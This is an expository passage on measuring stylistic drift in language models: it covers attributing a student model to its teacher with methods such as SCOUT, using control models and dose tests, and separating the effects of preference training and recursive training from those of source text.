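In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five larger models: two versions of Llama 3, two models from Mistral, and Gemma 2. The tasks included summarising news, answering common-sense questions and following general instructions. They then tried to tell from each student model's text which of the five had been its teacher.

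Comparing the texts directly mostly failed to identify the teacher. For a student of the smaller Llama model, word overlap on one set of science questions was 0.54 with the true teacher and 0.56 with both the larger Llama and Mixtral. On news summaries, word overlap was highest with the true teacher (0.71, against 0.60 for the runner-up), but similarity in meaning was slightly higher with the larger Llama. Across the models, a classifier using only the similarity score did about as well as chance.

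Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model, did no better. Gemma assigned much lower probability to film summaries from its own student than to those from other students, although one would expect a teacher to assign high probability to its own student's text.

The method that worked best replaced words with their parts of speech. "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb, and so does "Help us understand". Wadhwa and colleagues took the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech in the teachers' text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the teachers by these sequences, then applied it to the students' text. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for random guessing.

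A classifier given sequences of one to four words scored between 44% and 68%. The templates beat it on six of seven tasks, by 2 to 13 percentage points, and lost by one point on general instructions. The paper's running text gives different figures for three of the tasks, but the same method wins each time. So word sequences do contain information about the teacher. The method that failed added up all the overlap in one number, so words that every model uses for a given question counted as much as words that only one teacher uses often.

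Parts of speech probably help because they depend less on the subject than words do. A student that summarises medical papers has to use medical words whichever teacher it had, but it has more freedom in how it builds a sentence. The templates can help identify which source a model moved toward, but they don't capture vocabulary, so a list of markers is still necessary to show which words the model picked up.

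### How SCOUT compares a model with its possible teachers

SCOUT, which *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* introduced in September 2026, also uses parts of speech. It needs only text from the student and from a pool of candidate teachers, and works as follows:

1. Have the student and every candidate answer the same prompts, 200 in most of the tests. Keep the first 2,000 characters of each answer, replace the words with their parts of speech, and count every sequence of three, four or five.
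2. Average each candidate's counts over all the prompts. The result is the candidate's profile.
3. Remove the sequences that all candidates use at similar rates. For each sequence, SCOUT divides the standard deviation of its rate across candidates by its average rate, and drops the 15% of sequences with the lowest values.
4. For each prompt, measure the distance between the student's counts and each profile. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts, so it is 0 if they have the same proportions and 1 if they have no sequence in common.
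5. Compare each distance with the distances between the candidates themselves.

The profiles show recognisable habits. On mathematics problems, Qwen-3-8B often writes "let me", Llama 3.3 writes headings such as "Step 1", and GPT-OSS-120B leaves out subjects and articles, as in "Need third". Llama 3 70B wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers.

The fifth step is necessary because some candidates are close to everyone. A model with a bland style will be near most students, including those it never taught. SCOUT therefore treats every other candidate as if it were a suspect. Let δᵢ(S, T) be the student's distance from candidate T on prompt i, μᵢ(T) the average distance of the other candidates from T on that prompt, and σ(T) the standard deviation of all those distances. With N prompts, the score is

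Z(S, T) = (1/N) Σᵢ [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T).

The candidate with the lowest score is the likeliest teacher. An invented example with three candidates shows what each part of the formula does:

| Candidate | Student's distance | Other candidates' average distance | Their spread, σ | Difference | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −2.0 |
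| C | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.04 | −0.14 | −3.5 |

The student is closest to A, but so are the other models. Once the average distance from each source is subtracted, B looks most likely, with a gap of 0.20 compared with 0.14 for C. But distances from B vary a lot, so its gap is only two standard deviations, while C's is three and a half, and C would therefore be the source identified by SCOUT.

### The descendants of DeepSeek-R1

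The main test checked whether R1's style survived when other groups trained distilled models further. DeepSeek had distilled R1 into two small models built on Qwen2.5-Math, from which other groups made twelve public models. Ten were trained further with reward or self-play and no new text from R1, while the other two were trained on more of R1's answers. The table shows for how many of the twelve each method picked R1 from ten candidates.

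| Method | Mathematics (OpenMathInstruct) | Mathematics (s1) | Conversation (OASST1) | Conversation (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Part-of-speech templates | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| DistillDetect | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

The two judges are language models that read the answers and chose the candidate with the most similar style. DistillDetect compares the probabilities that the student and an earlier version of it assign to the candidates' text. It had the advantage of access to the model from before distillation. When the researchers gave it the distilled model instead, as an outsider might do by mistake, it got only 3 of 12 right on mathematics.

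SCOUT's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because all twelve models have the same teacher, R1, and come from just two parents. A method that always output "R1" would also score 12 of 12. The check against this is a test on Qwen2.5-Math models from before distillation. SCOUT correctly selected a candidate other than R1 for them on all four prompt sets, but there were only two such models.

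The conversation results also depend on the settings. Without the comparison between candidates, the same profiles still identified R1 for all twelve descendants on mathematics, but for only two on one conversation set and one on the other. On mathematics, removing anywhere from 0% to 50% of the sequences identified R1 for all twelve. On OASST1, removing 10% or 15% also identified it for all twelve, but removing 5% did so for only five and removing 25% for only one. Anyone who uses SCOUT with new candidates should try several removal percentages, preferably on students with known teachers.

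SCOUT needs few prompts when it works. With five, it got an average of 10.7 of the 12 descendants right on OpenMathInstruct and 11.7 on Dolly.

### Measuring movement toward a teacher

Naming the closest candidate does not show that a model has moved. It may have been closest to that candidate all along. For cases where the starting model is available, SCOUT has a second measure, which comes nearer to drift as the previous sections defined it. For a known teacher T, it takes the average lead of T over the other candidates T′,

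G(S) = average over T′ of [Z(S, T′) − Z(S, T)],

and subtracts the starting model's lead from the trained model's:

ΔG = G(trained model) − G(starting model).

Rearranging the terms shows that ΔG is the fall in the distance score for T minus the average fall for the other candidates. Suppose the starting model in the invented example had scores of −0.2 for A, −0.3 for B and −0.1 for C, and training lowered them by 0.2, 1.7 and 3.4. For C, ΔG is 3.4 minus the average of 0.2 and 1.7, or 2.45. For B, ΔG is −0.1 even though the model moved much closer to B, because it moved even further toward C. If the model moves toward AI-generated text in general, so that every candidate's score falls by the same amount, ΔG is zero.

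The researchers computed ΔG for thirteen series of public models, from the base model through distillation to later training. Together, the series had five main teachers, including R1 and GPT-4o. ΔG was positive right after distillation and at every later stage, on both mathematics sets. Dream-7B had trained on answers from two known teachers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ΔG was also positive for both. Dream-7B is a diffusion model, which fills in a whole text step by step rather than writing from left to right.

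A positive ΔG is easy to get, though, because the values sum to zero across all candidates, as in the example, so some candidates come out positive after almost any training. Thirteen positive results for the right teacher are unlikely to be luck, but the series are not independent (four of them used closely related training data with text from GPT-4o). A positive ΔG also does not mean that the teacher had the highest value of all candidates.

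A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained small "student" models on about 1,000 mathematics answers from one of three teacher models, and kept the nineteen students whose mathematics results improved. To rule out decoding settings as the only difference between the teachers, they repeated the training with identical settings for all three. All nineteen students moved further toward their own teacher than toward any other candidate. For seventeen of them, the researchers could also shuffle the teacher labels among comparable students. Of the 15,552 possible assignments, the true one gave the largest average movement toward the assigned teacher (p = 0.00006).

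Length does not explain the result either. Choosing the teacher whose answers were closest in number of characters identified the right teacher for every student of GPT-OSS-120B but for none of Qwen's. All nineteen students still moved toward their teachers when the researchers standardised the formatting or looked at only 500 characters from the start, the end or a random place.

This experiment left out the five students whose results did not improve, so it doesn't show whether a model can take on a teacher's style from training that doesn't improve its results.

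### Students that are still easy to tell from their teachers

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues found in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (October 2026) that students are easy to tell apart from their teachers, even if they take on their teachers' habits. They had three teachers and their students answer 799 mostly open-ended prompts, then trained a classifier to identify which of the two had written an answer from its word choice, grammar, formatting and meaning. Guessing would have been right half the time.

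| Teacher and student | Original text | After paraphrasing and removal of formatting and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Minitron 4B | 74.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, Minitron 8B | 99.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% | 62.8% |

For comparison, the classifier's accuracy was between 61% and 72% on pairs of ordinary Llama models. It therefore distinguished the Llama student from its teacher more accurately than it distinguished any two of these models from each other.

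This is consistent with the SCOUT results, because SCOUT tests which candidate a student resembles most, while the classifier tests for any difference between two models. For the marker "highlight" in the earlier example, the trained model had moved 44% of the way to the source. But with 1,000 windows from each, the remaining gap between them (7% against 12%) is almost four standard errors, so the two are still easy to tell apart.

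A classifier's success is also weak evidence of how far a student has moved. Almost perfect accuracy for the Mistral pair could come from one conspicuous difference in habit, even if everything else is very similar. Modarres and colleagues did not examine the students before distillation or describe their training.

In another experiment, closer to drift, they trained two models on mathematics problems with LoRA, a technique that stores the result of training as a separate adjustment to the model, and then applied between 5% and 100% of that adjustment. The more they applied, the easier it was to tell the model from its original, but neighbouring strengths were hard to distinguish. Going by word choice, the classifier could tell the adjusted Llama models from the original 60% of the time on average, but from the next weaker version only 52% of the time. A model can thus change a good deal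 in steps too small to notice, which is a reason to compare it with the starting model and not just with the previous version.

Open-ended prompts make it easier to tell which source a model resembles, because they leave more of the wording to the model. When Modarres and colleagues had a classifier identify which of eight models from different companies had written a text, it was right for 95% of answers that gave advice and 88% of creative texts. It was right for only 36% of rewritten passages, where the original passage determines most of the wording.

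### When the true source is missing

A method that must choose from a list will name a source even if the real one isn't on it. In the test on models distilled from R1, SCOUT had to pick one of ten candidates, so it also assigned a "teacher" to the two pre-distillation models.

SCOUT can abstain from naming a candidate. It names one only if the gap between the lowest and second-lowest scores, which is 1.5 in the invented example, exceeds a threshold set using other students whose teachers are known. The gap must also be statistically significant on two prompt sets, and the same candidate must have the lowest score on both.

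The researchers tested this by removing the true teacher from the pool. SCOUT then named no teacher for any of the 19 students trained on mathematics or the 19 trained on conversation. DistillDetect wrongly named a teacher for between 3 and 12 students out of 19, depending on the task and on how the researchers set the threshold. With the true teacher back in the pool, SCOUT identified it for 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students.

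SCOUT's accuracy is sensitive to the threshold and the filter. When the researchers set the threshold without using any students of the teacher in question, as is normally necessary with a new source, correct decisions on the mathematics students fell from 74 to 58 out of 76. When the filter removed 25% of sequences instead of 15%, SCOUT wrongly named a teacher for at least 13 of the 19 mathematics students. The study tested abstention only on newly distilled students, so how well it works after further training is unknown.

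If SCOUT abstains, that means only that no candidate stands out. It does not clear any of them.

The agents on a source like Moltbook run on language models that also write elsewhere, so a model trained on their posts might move toward the general style of those models. Distinguishing this from a move toward Moltbook itself would require a pool that contains both the posts and ordinary text from the models behind them.

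### Related candidates and shared ancestry

The opposite problem arises when the pool contains several versions of the same source. The researchers took seven models distilled from R1 and, for each one, added the other six to the ten original candidates. SCOUT had picked R1 for all seven models with the original pool, but did so for only one with the larger pool. The number of models for which part-of-speech templates picked R1 fell from five to one, and both judges also picked R1 for only one model with the larger pool.

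This happens because the added models, like the suspect, had learned from R1, and they may resemble the suspect more than R1 does. SCOUT's calibration could in principle make this worse, because having many of R1's students in the pool lowers the average distance from R1, so any one student's closeness to R1 stands out less. But the uncalibrated distances did no better, so the resemblance between students is probably the main cause. In such cases, it is safer to name a family of sources than a single one.

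DistillDetect still picked R1 for six of the seven suspects, because it could compare each one with the model from before distillation. This is encouraging for measuring drift, because the starting model is normally available. But DistillDetect did badly on conversation, and no one has tested whether SCOUT's ΔG would still work with such a pool.

Shared ancestry can mislead even when the pool has no close relatives of the source. A student built on a small Gemma model may resemble a large Gemma model just because Google made both. SCOUT's calibration removes a candidate's closeness to students in general, so the large Gemma model gets the same correction for every student, whether or not that student is a Gemma model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* proves that no correction of this type can in general remove an affinity between a particular student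 and a particular candidate.

Comparing the trained model with its starting model should remove most of this effect. Any resemblance the starting model already had to the large Gemma model is in both measurements and cancels out, provided that training leaves it unchanged. The remaining difference arose during training, and a control model can then show whether the text from the source caused it.

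### How later training hides an earlier source

R1's style remained after training by reward, but training on a new teacher's answers might have replaced it. In a further experiment, the researchers trained students of one teacher on 800 answers from another. After 5% of this second round, or 40 answers, SCOUT identified the new teacher for 16 of 36 students. It did so for 33 after 15%, and for all 36 from 25% onward. SCOUT's identification did not change for any of the 18 students that continued with their first teacher.

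To check whether the first teacher had simply dropped to second place, the researchers repeated the experiment with 18 students and removed the new teacher from the pool of candidates. Early in the second round, SCOUT still identified the first teacher for every student. By the end, it did so for only 6 of the 18, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

Refining the method can't make it always identify a model's training history from text alone. Suppose two training histories are equally likely, and let V be the total variation distance between the distributions of text they produce, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then no test based only on the text can identify the correct history more than (1 + V)/2 of the time. If V is 0.2, the best possible test is right 60% of the time. A developer who wants to know whether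 a model has moved toward a particular source should therefore save its output right after training on that source, before any further fine-tuning.

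## How can one show that the training data caused the shift?

In the invented example, the share of windows with the word "highlight" rose from 3% to 7% after training on the source. The source text is only one possible cause. Almost any further training changes a model's word use somewhat. The source may also cover subjects in which the word is common, whoever writes about them. The developer may have trained the model on human preferences in the same period, or someone may have changed the prompts or decoding settings between the two measurements. The trained model may also have copied words from AI-generated text in its context.

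Prompts, settings and surrounding text are the cheapest causes to rule out, because checking them takes no training.

### Prompts and surrounding text

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features, such as bullet points and "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models. Headings were on average 169 times as frequent as in large samples of the kind of text that models train on, while semicolons were only 3% as frequent. Mahapatra attributes much of this to what people ask models to write. Training data contains all kinds of documents, but prompts mostly call for formal explanations, where headings and lists are common anyway.

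This effect can be large. Suppose "in conclusion" appears in 5% of human explanations and 0.1% of other human texts, and explanations make up 2% of the collection. The phrase then appears in about 0.2% of the whole collection. A model that writes only explanations, and uses the phrase as often as people do in explanations, would seem to use it 25 times too often.

Using identical prompts removes most, but not all, of this problem from a measurement of drift. A model trained on forum posts might answer a question with a chatty post where it used to write a short essay. Its markers would then change because it had switched genre. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that models' style shifts differ by genre and that there is no single "AI language". The two models have less room to switch genre when they continue the same human texts, as in Juzek's studies.

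A model can also pick up words from its context window, which is all the text it can see as it writes, including instructions, earlier messages and documents. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, tested this in groups of 12 AI agents, without training the models. Each group discussed a question about online platforms, such as whether to label AI-generated content, over six rounds of short posts. In the control condition, the agents saw only the topic. In the feed condition, each agent also saw five of its peers' posts from the previous round, starting in round two, ranked by the agents' likes.

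The researchers then compared the 12 final posts in each group, using a similarity score that gives more weight to words that appear in few of the posts. The score is 0 for two posts with no words in common and 1 for two with the same words in the same proportions. The feed raised the average score by 0.0082 with four small models (95% interval 0.0043 to 0.0121) and by 0.0109 with three larger ones (0.0069 to 0.0151). The effect was positive for every topic and for six of the seven models.

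The effect is small, and the experiment measured how much the agents sounded like each other, not whether they moved toward an outside source. It also can't separate the effect of reading other agents' posts from the effect of ranking them. But it shows that a group's vocabulary can converge without any training.

An agent that reads a forum, searches the web or keeps notes from earlier sessions could pick up the same wording from that material without being trained on it. The starting model and the trained model should therefore both write in fresh sessions that contain none of it. To measure how much the surrounding text contributes, one can test both models with and without some of the source's posts in context. Suppose the starting model uses "highlight" in 3% of text windows without the posts and 5% with them, while the trained model uses it in 7% and 8%. Without the posts, training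 accounts for an increase of 4 points. Comparing the trained model with the posts to the starting model without them would wrongly attribute 5 points to training.

### Training a control model

Ruling out the other causes requires a control model trained in the same way on matched text from another source. Any effects of training that don't depend on the text should appear in both models.

Suppose the control model in the example uses "highlight" in 40 of 1,000 windows. The trained model rose by 4 percentage points and the control model by 1, so 3 points remain. The starting model's count cancels out, because (70 − 30) − (40 − 30) is just 70 − 40. If the windows are independent, the 95% interval is

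3 ± 1.96 × √( 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 ) ≈ 3 ± 2.0 percentage points.

The source's effect is therefore probably real, but it could be as small as 1 point. The estimate falls from 44% to 33% of the 9-point gap between the starting model and the source.

That interval covers only chance differences in what the two models wrote. Training is also random, for example in the order in which the model sees the texts, so a second model trained on the same data would come out slightly different. If results from such repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval for one trained model and one control model widens to about ±3.4 points, which includes zero. With five runs of each, and 1,000 windows per run, it narrows to about ±1.5. More windows from a single pair of models can't replace these extra runs.

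The choice of control text determines which explanations remain:

| Control text | What it rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human posts from another forum | Further training as such, and most of the genre | Subject, AI authorship, or this source |
| Human posts on the same subjects | Subject as well | AI authorship in general, or this source |
| Posts on the same subjects by other AI models | AI authorship in general as well | This source |

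The starting model is worth measuring even though its count cancels out, because the control model can move too. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared excerpts by human writers with excerpts by AI models. Both expert and lay readers preferred the AI excerpts after the researchers had fine-tuned the models on books. The paper suggests that this training may have removed clichés and ornate language that experts had used to spot AI writing. The evidence is readers' preferences, not word counts, but a control model trained on human text could plausibly lose AI habits in the same way.

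If the control model's count fell from 30 windows to 10, the difference between it and the trained model would be 6 points. Four of those would come from the trained model using "highlight" more, and two from the control model using it less. The whole 6 points would still be the effect of training on one text rather than the other, but the trained model would have moved only 4 points toward the source.

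### The Moltbook Files

In May 2026, Brach and colleagues published what they believe is the first study of training a model on Moltbook posts, and it is the clearest example of why a control matters. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at three strengths on posts from the site's first 12 days (27 January to 7 February 2026). They ran the light version through the posts once, the medium twice and the heavy three times, and allowed a larger adjustment to the model at each higher strength. For the control, they repeated all three with the same number of Reddit posts.

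The models took TruthfulQA and also answered open-ended questions that other researchers had designed to test whether training on narrow data makes a model behave badly in general. Another language model, DeepSeek-3.2, scored those answers for alignment from 1 to 100.

| Training | TruthfulQA after Moltbook | TruthfulQA after Reddit | Alignment after Moltbook | Alignment after Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
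| None | 36.6% | 36.6% | 93.1 ± 3.7 | 93.1 ± 3.7 |
| Light | 23.1% | 20.9% | 90.6 ± 3.9 | 92.5 ± 4.1 |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% | 80.0 ± 15.3 | 75.0 ± 16.8 |
| Heavy | 18.7% | 21.4% | 92.5 ± 6.6 | 86.9 ± 2.6 |

Comparison with the Reddit models suggests that most of the drop in truthfulness came from training on forum posts of any kind. Without that comparison, posts by AI agents would seem to have caused the large drop. After light training, the Moltbook model was more truthful than the Reddit model.

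The Moltbook scores keep falling as training gets heavier, while the Reddit scores stay level, so the agents' posts may do some extra harm in large amounts. But the evidence for this is weak. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so if the two heavy-training scores were independent, the 2.7-point difference between them would have an interval of about ±3.9 points. Comparing the models question by question could narrow the interval, but Brach and colleagues give no intervals for this test. They also trained only one model for each cell of the table.

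The alignment scores don't show an effect specific to Moltbook either. The paper's text describes a consistent decline to 70–80% after training on Moltbook, but only the medium model scored that low, and its interval is very wide. The medium model scored even lower after training on Reddit.

The control also has weaknesses. Brach and colleagues matched the number of posts, but not their length or subject. Much of Moltbook is about minting crypto tokens, agents' memory, consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. The site is also repetitive, partly because agents post from templates, and about 16% of the posts' embeddings were exact duplicates. A model trained on such posts in three passes may be affected by the repetition rather than by who wrote them. The Reddit collection dates from 2025, so some of its posts may be AI-written, which would make the control too similar to Moltbook.

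Most importantly, the study measured truthfulness and alignment, not word use. Truthfulness and word use can change independently. For example, a model could adopt the agents' vocabulary and be no less truthful than the Reddit model.

Because Brach and colleagues released the posts and the trained models, other researchers could measure drift without training anything. They would build a list of markers from the Moltbook posts, then give the starting model and the six trained models the same prompts. At each training strength, they would take the share of the gap that the Moltbook model closed and subtract the share that the Reddit model closed. The difference would estimate how much of the drift came from the agents' posts rather than from forum posts in general. Prompts for letters and essays would show whether any new habits extend beyond forum writing.

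The change from the starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct already writes like a chatbot, and training on Reddit may make it sound less like one, so the Reddit and Moltbook models could differ greatly even if the Moltbook models had hardly moved. Telling a move toward Moltbook from a move toward AI writing in general would also require texts by other AI models.

### Preference training as the cause

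Someone who compares two releases of a commercial model usually has no control model, and the developer may have run new preference training between them. The best evidence that preference training alone can change a model's vocabulary comes from Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The instruct model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did.

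An instruct model has had other training besides preference training, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer texts with these words. They had the instruct model write up to 500 versions each of 50 abstracts, and discarded any version that contained one of the best-known AI words, such as "delve". From the rest they chose 30 pairs of versions of about the same length, one with many words from their list and the other with few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favored the version with more of the words.

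A preference that slight would not be noticeable in any single rating, but training on many ratings could lead a model to overuse these words. The experiment did not train a model, so it shows that raters' preferences could cause the overuse but does not measure how much they did. The researchers also picked the pairs that differed most in these words, and the versions with more of them may be better or worse in other ways that affected the ratings.

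Mahapatra reaches the opposite conclusion. In four pairs of base and instruct models, the instruct model's use of the 24 features did not differ significantly from the base model's (all p-values above 0.25). But this is weak evidence of no effect, because with only 24 features and so much variation between them, even a large change can fail to reach significance. The average ratio to ordinary usage rose 13-fold in one pair, more than doubled in two others, and fell by 14% in the fourth. These averages depend heavily on a few extreme features, and headings alone account for more than four fifths of the average for the instruct model with the 13-fold rise.

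One of Mahapatra's results counts against preference training as the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, overused "delve into" more than any other model in the study, at about 178 times its rate in the comparison text. It may have learned the phrase from AI-generated pages in its pretraining data, or the prompts may have called for the kind of text where the phrase is common.

The comparison by Anand and colleagues is less open to the objection about prompts, because base and instruct models continued the same human openings at similar lengths. Besides running AI detectors, they measured the length of the word sequences that each continuation shared with a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five genres, from news to fiction, the human continuations overlapped most with that collection, followed by the base models' and then the instruct models'. The training after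 the base stage therefore seems to move models away from ordinary human writing, but it is unclear which part of that training does so.

This training often includes AI-generated text as well. The instructions and answers that turn a base model into an instruct model may come from another model, as with the phrase "I hope it is correct" in Tulu 3, so the change from base to instruct can include drift toward that other model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) has the same problem with davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model that came close to human style. The paper gives two reasons. The model had no instruction or preference training, and it was the last one in the comparison that had not trained on text from earlier language models. Since both were true of the same model, its output can't show which one mattered.

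A developer who saved the model's output before preference training began can separate the effect of the training data from the effect of preference training. If only the finished model matters, the control model needs the same preference training as the trained model.

### The Triangulated Preference Shift

Outsiders can't do this, but they can often get the base and instruct versions of a model. Juzek and colleagues designed the Triangulated Preference Shift for this case. It estimates how much of a word's overuse arose after the base stage. If H, B and I are the word's prevalence in human text, the base model's text and the instruct model's text, the score is

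TPS = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H).

The first term is the smaller of the instruct model's leads over people and over the base model, so the instruct model must use the word more than both do. The second term penalizes any overuse that the base model already had.

In the paper's example, a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the instruct model's. The instruct model's rate is 10 points above the human rate and 8 points above the base model's, and the base model's rate is 2 points above the human rate. The score is therefore 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06.

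But the prevalence rose by 8 points after the base stage, not 6. Whenever the base model uses a word more than people do, I − B is the smaller lead, and the formula becomes

(I − B) − (B − H) = (I − H) − 2(B − H).

The score thus subtracts the base model's excess twice, once in I − B and again in the penalty. If the base model had used the word in 18% of windows, the score would be −0.06, even though later training had raised the prevalence by 2 points. The score also understates the rise when the base model uses a word less than people do. With a base prevalence of 6%, the score would be 0.10, although the prevalence had risen by 14 points.

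The score is therefore a conservative way to find words that became overused mainly after the base stage, but a poor estimate of how much later training changed their use. I − B is a simpler and more accurate estimate of that change. Across six model families, the highest-scoring words included "these", "furthermore" and "crucial", so the score finds familiar AI vocabulary without a hand-picked list.

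Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, also compute the score for whole texts and divide the instruct model's result by the base model's. The ratio was above 1 in every family, from 1.19 for Llama-3.1 to 1.73 for Falcon-3. A ratio above 1 is almost inevitable, because a word can have a positive score only if the instruct model uses it in more windows than the base model does. Text from the instruct model will therefore nearly always contain more of the high-scoring words. The differences between families are more informative than the fact that all the ratios exceed 1.

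Ming and colleagues also point out that the score is observational. It can't establish a cause or separate the effects of instruction training from those of preference training, so it can't replace a control model when measuring drift. With the human reference at 2%, the starting model at 3% and the trained model at 7%, the score for "highlight" would be 4 − 1 = 3 points. Using the control model also gave 3 points, but only by coincidence, because the score subtracts the starting model's existing overuse, while the control removes what training on other text would have added.

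### Varying the share of source text

A dose test trains several models on mixtures with different shares of source text. If the source text caused the drift, a larger share should usually cause more of it. The rest of each mixture should be matched control text, with the total kept the same, so that models given more source text don't also train for longer.

Suppose a share w of the training text comes from the source and the rest from the control text, and nothing in a passage shows which one it came from. Training then pulls the model's probability for a word toward w times its frequency in the source plus (1 − w) times its frequency in the control text. If the model's word use changes in proportion, drift plotted against w is a straight line. In the example, "highlight" would appear in 4% of windows after training with no source text, 5.5% with half and 7% with only source text.

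A dose test could compare five separately trained models, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% source text in their training data. With 1,000 windows from each model, it would estimate the effect of the full dose at 3 ± 1.8 points. Splitting the same 5,000 windows between only the 0% and 100% models would reduce the margin to ±1.3, so a dose test isn't the most efficient way to measure the size of the effect. It is useful because an accident in one training run could easily produce a difference between two models but is unlikely to produce a steady rise across five.

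The share can have a different role when models train repeatedly on their own output. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, solved this case exactly for very simple models. In the simplest, a collection has M word positions, and a given word fills k of them. In each generation, a share α of the positions gets new words, drawn at random according to the collection's current frequencies. The word's frequency stays the same on average but fluctuates by chance, and a word that reaches zero can never come back.

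Eventually the word either disappears, with probability 1 − k/M, or takes over the whole collection, with probability k/M. These probabilities don't depend on the share α, but α does affect how fast the word's frequency drifts, because each generation adds variance proportional to α(2 − α). Replacing the whole collection each time makes the frequency drift about 2.3 times as fast as replacing a quarter of it.

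Riis also ran the process on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, with a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 generations, 86% of the original vocabulary survived when the model replaced a quarter of the text in each generation, 84% when it replaced half, and 47% when it replaced all of it. The drop from half to full replacement is larger than one would expect from the formula for speed, but that formula describes single words drawn independently, not three-word sequences.

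This theory concerns a model trained repeatedly on its own output, with no outside source or new human text. It doesn't predict the result of training once on Moltbook posts, where the share of posts in the training data should affect how far the model moves. It is relevant to models trained on a web full of text from earlier models. If no new human text is added, keeping the share of AI text too small to have a visible effect in one generation may only delay the loss of rare words.

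Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran a similar loop with real language models but also added fresh human text. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a new small base model on a growing pool of posts, had it write more, and added its posts to the pool along with new human ones. They measured the posts' quality and diversity of meaning but not which words the models used, so the results only suggest what a dose test for drift might find.

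With tweets, almost nothing changed when AI text made up a sixteenth of each addition. The losses grew at an eighth and a quarter, then levelled off from about half. With Wikipedia text, the losses were largest at intermediate shares. A dose test with only two or three shares could therefore miss an effect or give the wrong shape for it. The lack of a steady rise doesn't prove that the source had no effect.

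The kind of human text mattered too. Kovač and colleagues divided four of their collections into 800 groups of similar texts and ran the loop on each group at two shares of AI text. Quality and diversity fell more in groups with a more varied vocabulary and less in higher-quality groups. Quality also fell less in groups with more varied meanings and more in groups with longer texts. A control text should therefore resemble the source in length, quality and variety as well as subject. Otherwise, the two models could drift by different amounts for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text.

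When the researchers trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia text together, the effects mostly stayed within one kind of text. Of 21 significant links between a property of the data and a loss, only three crossed from one kind of text to another. The prompts stated which kind to write, which probably helped the models keep the kinds separate. If word use behaves similarly, a model trained on forum posts might show a clear dose effect when it writes forum posts but none when it writes essays, so a dose test should include both kinds of writing.

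Juzek and colleagues suggest a more direct dose test, in which researchers add a bias to the training data in controlled amounts and check whether it appears in the model's behaviour. To test the marker "highlight", they could replace it with "show" in none, half or all of the source's posts and leave everything else alone. The subject, length and quality of the posts would then be practically the same in every version. If the model's use of "highlight" rises only when the word is present in the posts, its presence caused the rise. If it rises even when every instance has been replaced, the model may have picked up a general style that includes the word, and counting the word in the training data would not have predicted the drift.

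## How can drift be separated from changes in fluency and accuracy?

In the invented example, the trained model uses "highlight" more often than the starting model did. Its fluency or accuracy may also have improved or worsened. Training can change a model's vocabulary, its quality (fluency and accuracy together), both or neither. The table shows what each outcome would look like if the control model had not changed at all.

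| What training changed | Windows with "highlight" | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3% → 3% | 70% → 70% |
| Vocabulary only | 3% → 7% | 70% → 70% |
| Quality only | 3% → 3% | 70% → 60% |
| Both | 3% → 7% | 70% → 60% |

If word use and accuracy both change, these figures can't show whether the changes are connected. A model that has learned to write like a forum user might use "highlight" more and, separately, have lost some knowledge of chemistry. Or a single new habit, such as writing short, confident posts, might have made it use the word more and leave out the reasoning that hard questions need.

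A claim that quality did not change also needs evidence. If two models each answer about 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the 95% interval for their difference in accuracy is roughly ±4 points, assuming their answers are independent. A test of this size could easily miss a loss of 2 points.

### What quality measures pick up besides quality

Perplexity, the measure of how improbable a model finds a text, has a simple formula. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens, then

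perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ ).

A perplexity of 41 means that the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among 41 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity on human text that the model has not seen means that it predicts human writing well. Perplexity can rise because the model has become worse at grammar or because it now gives a higher probability to "underscores" where people write "shows".

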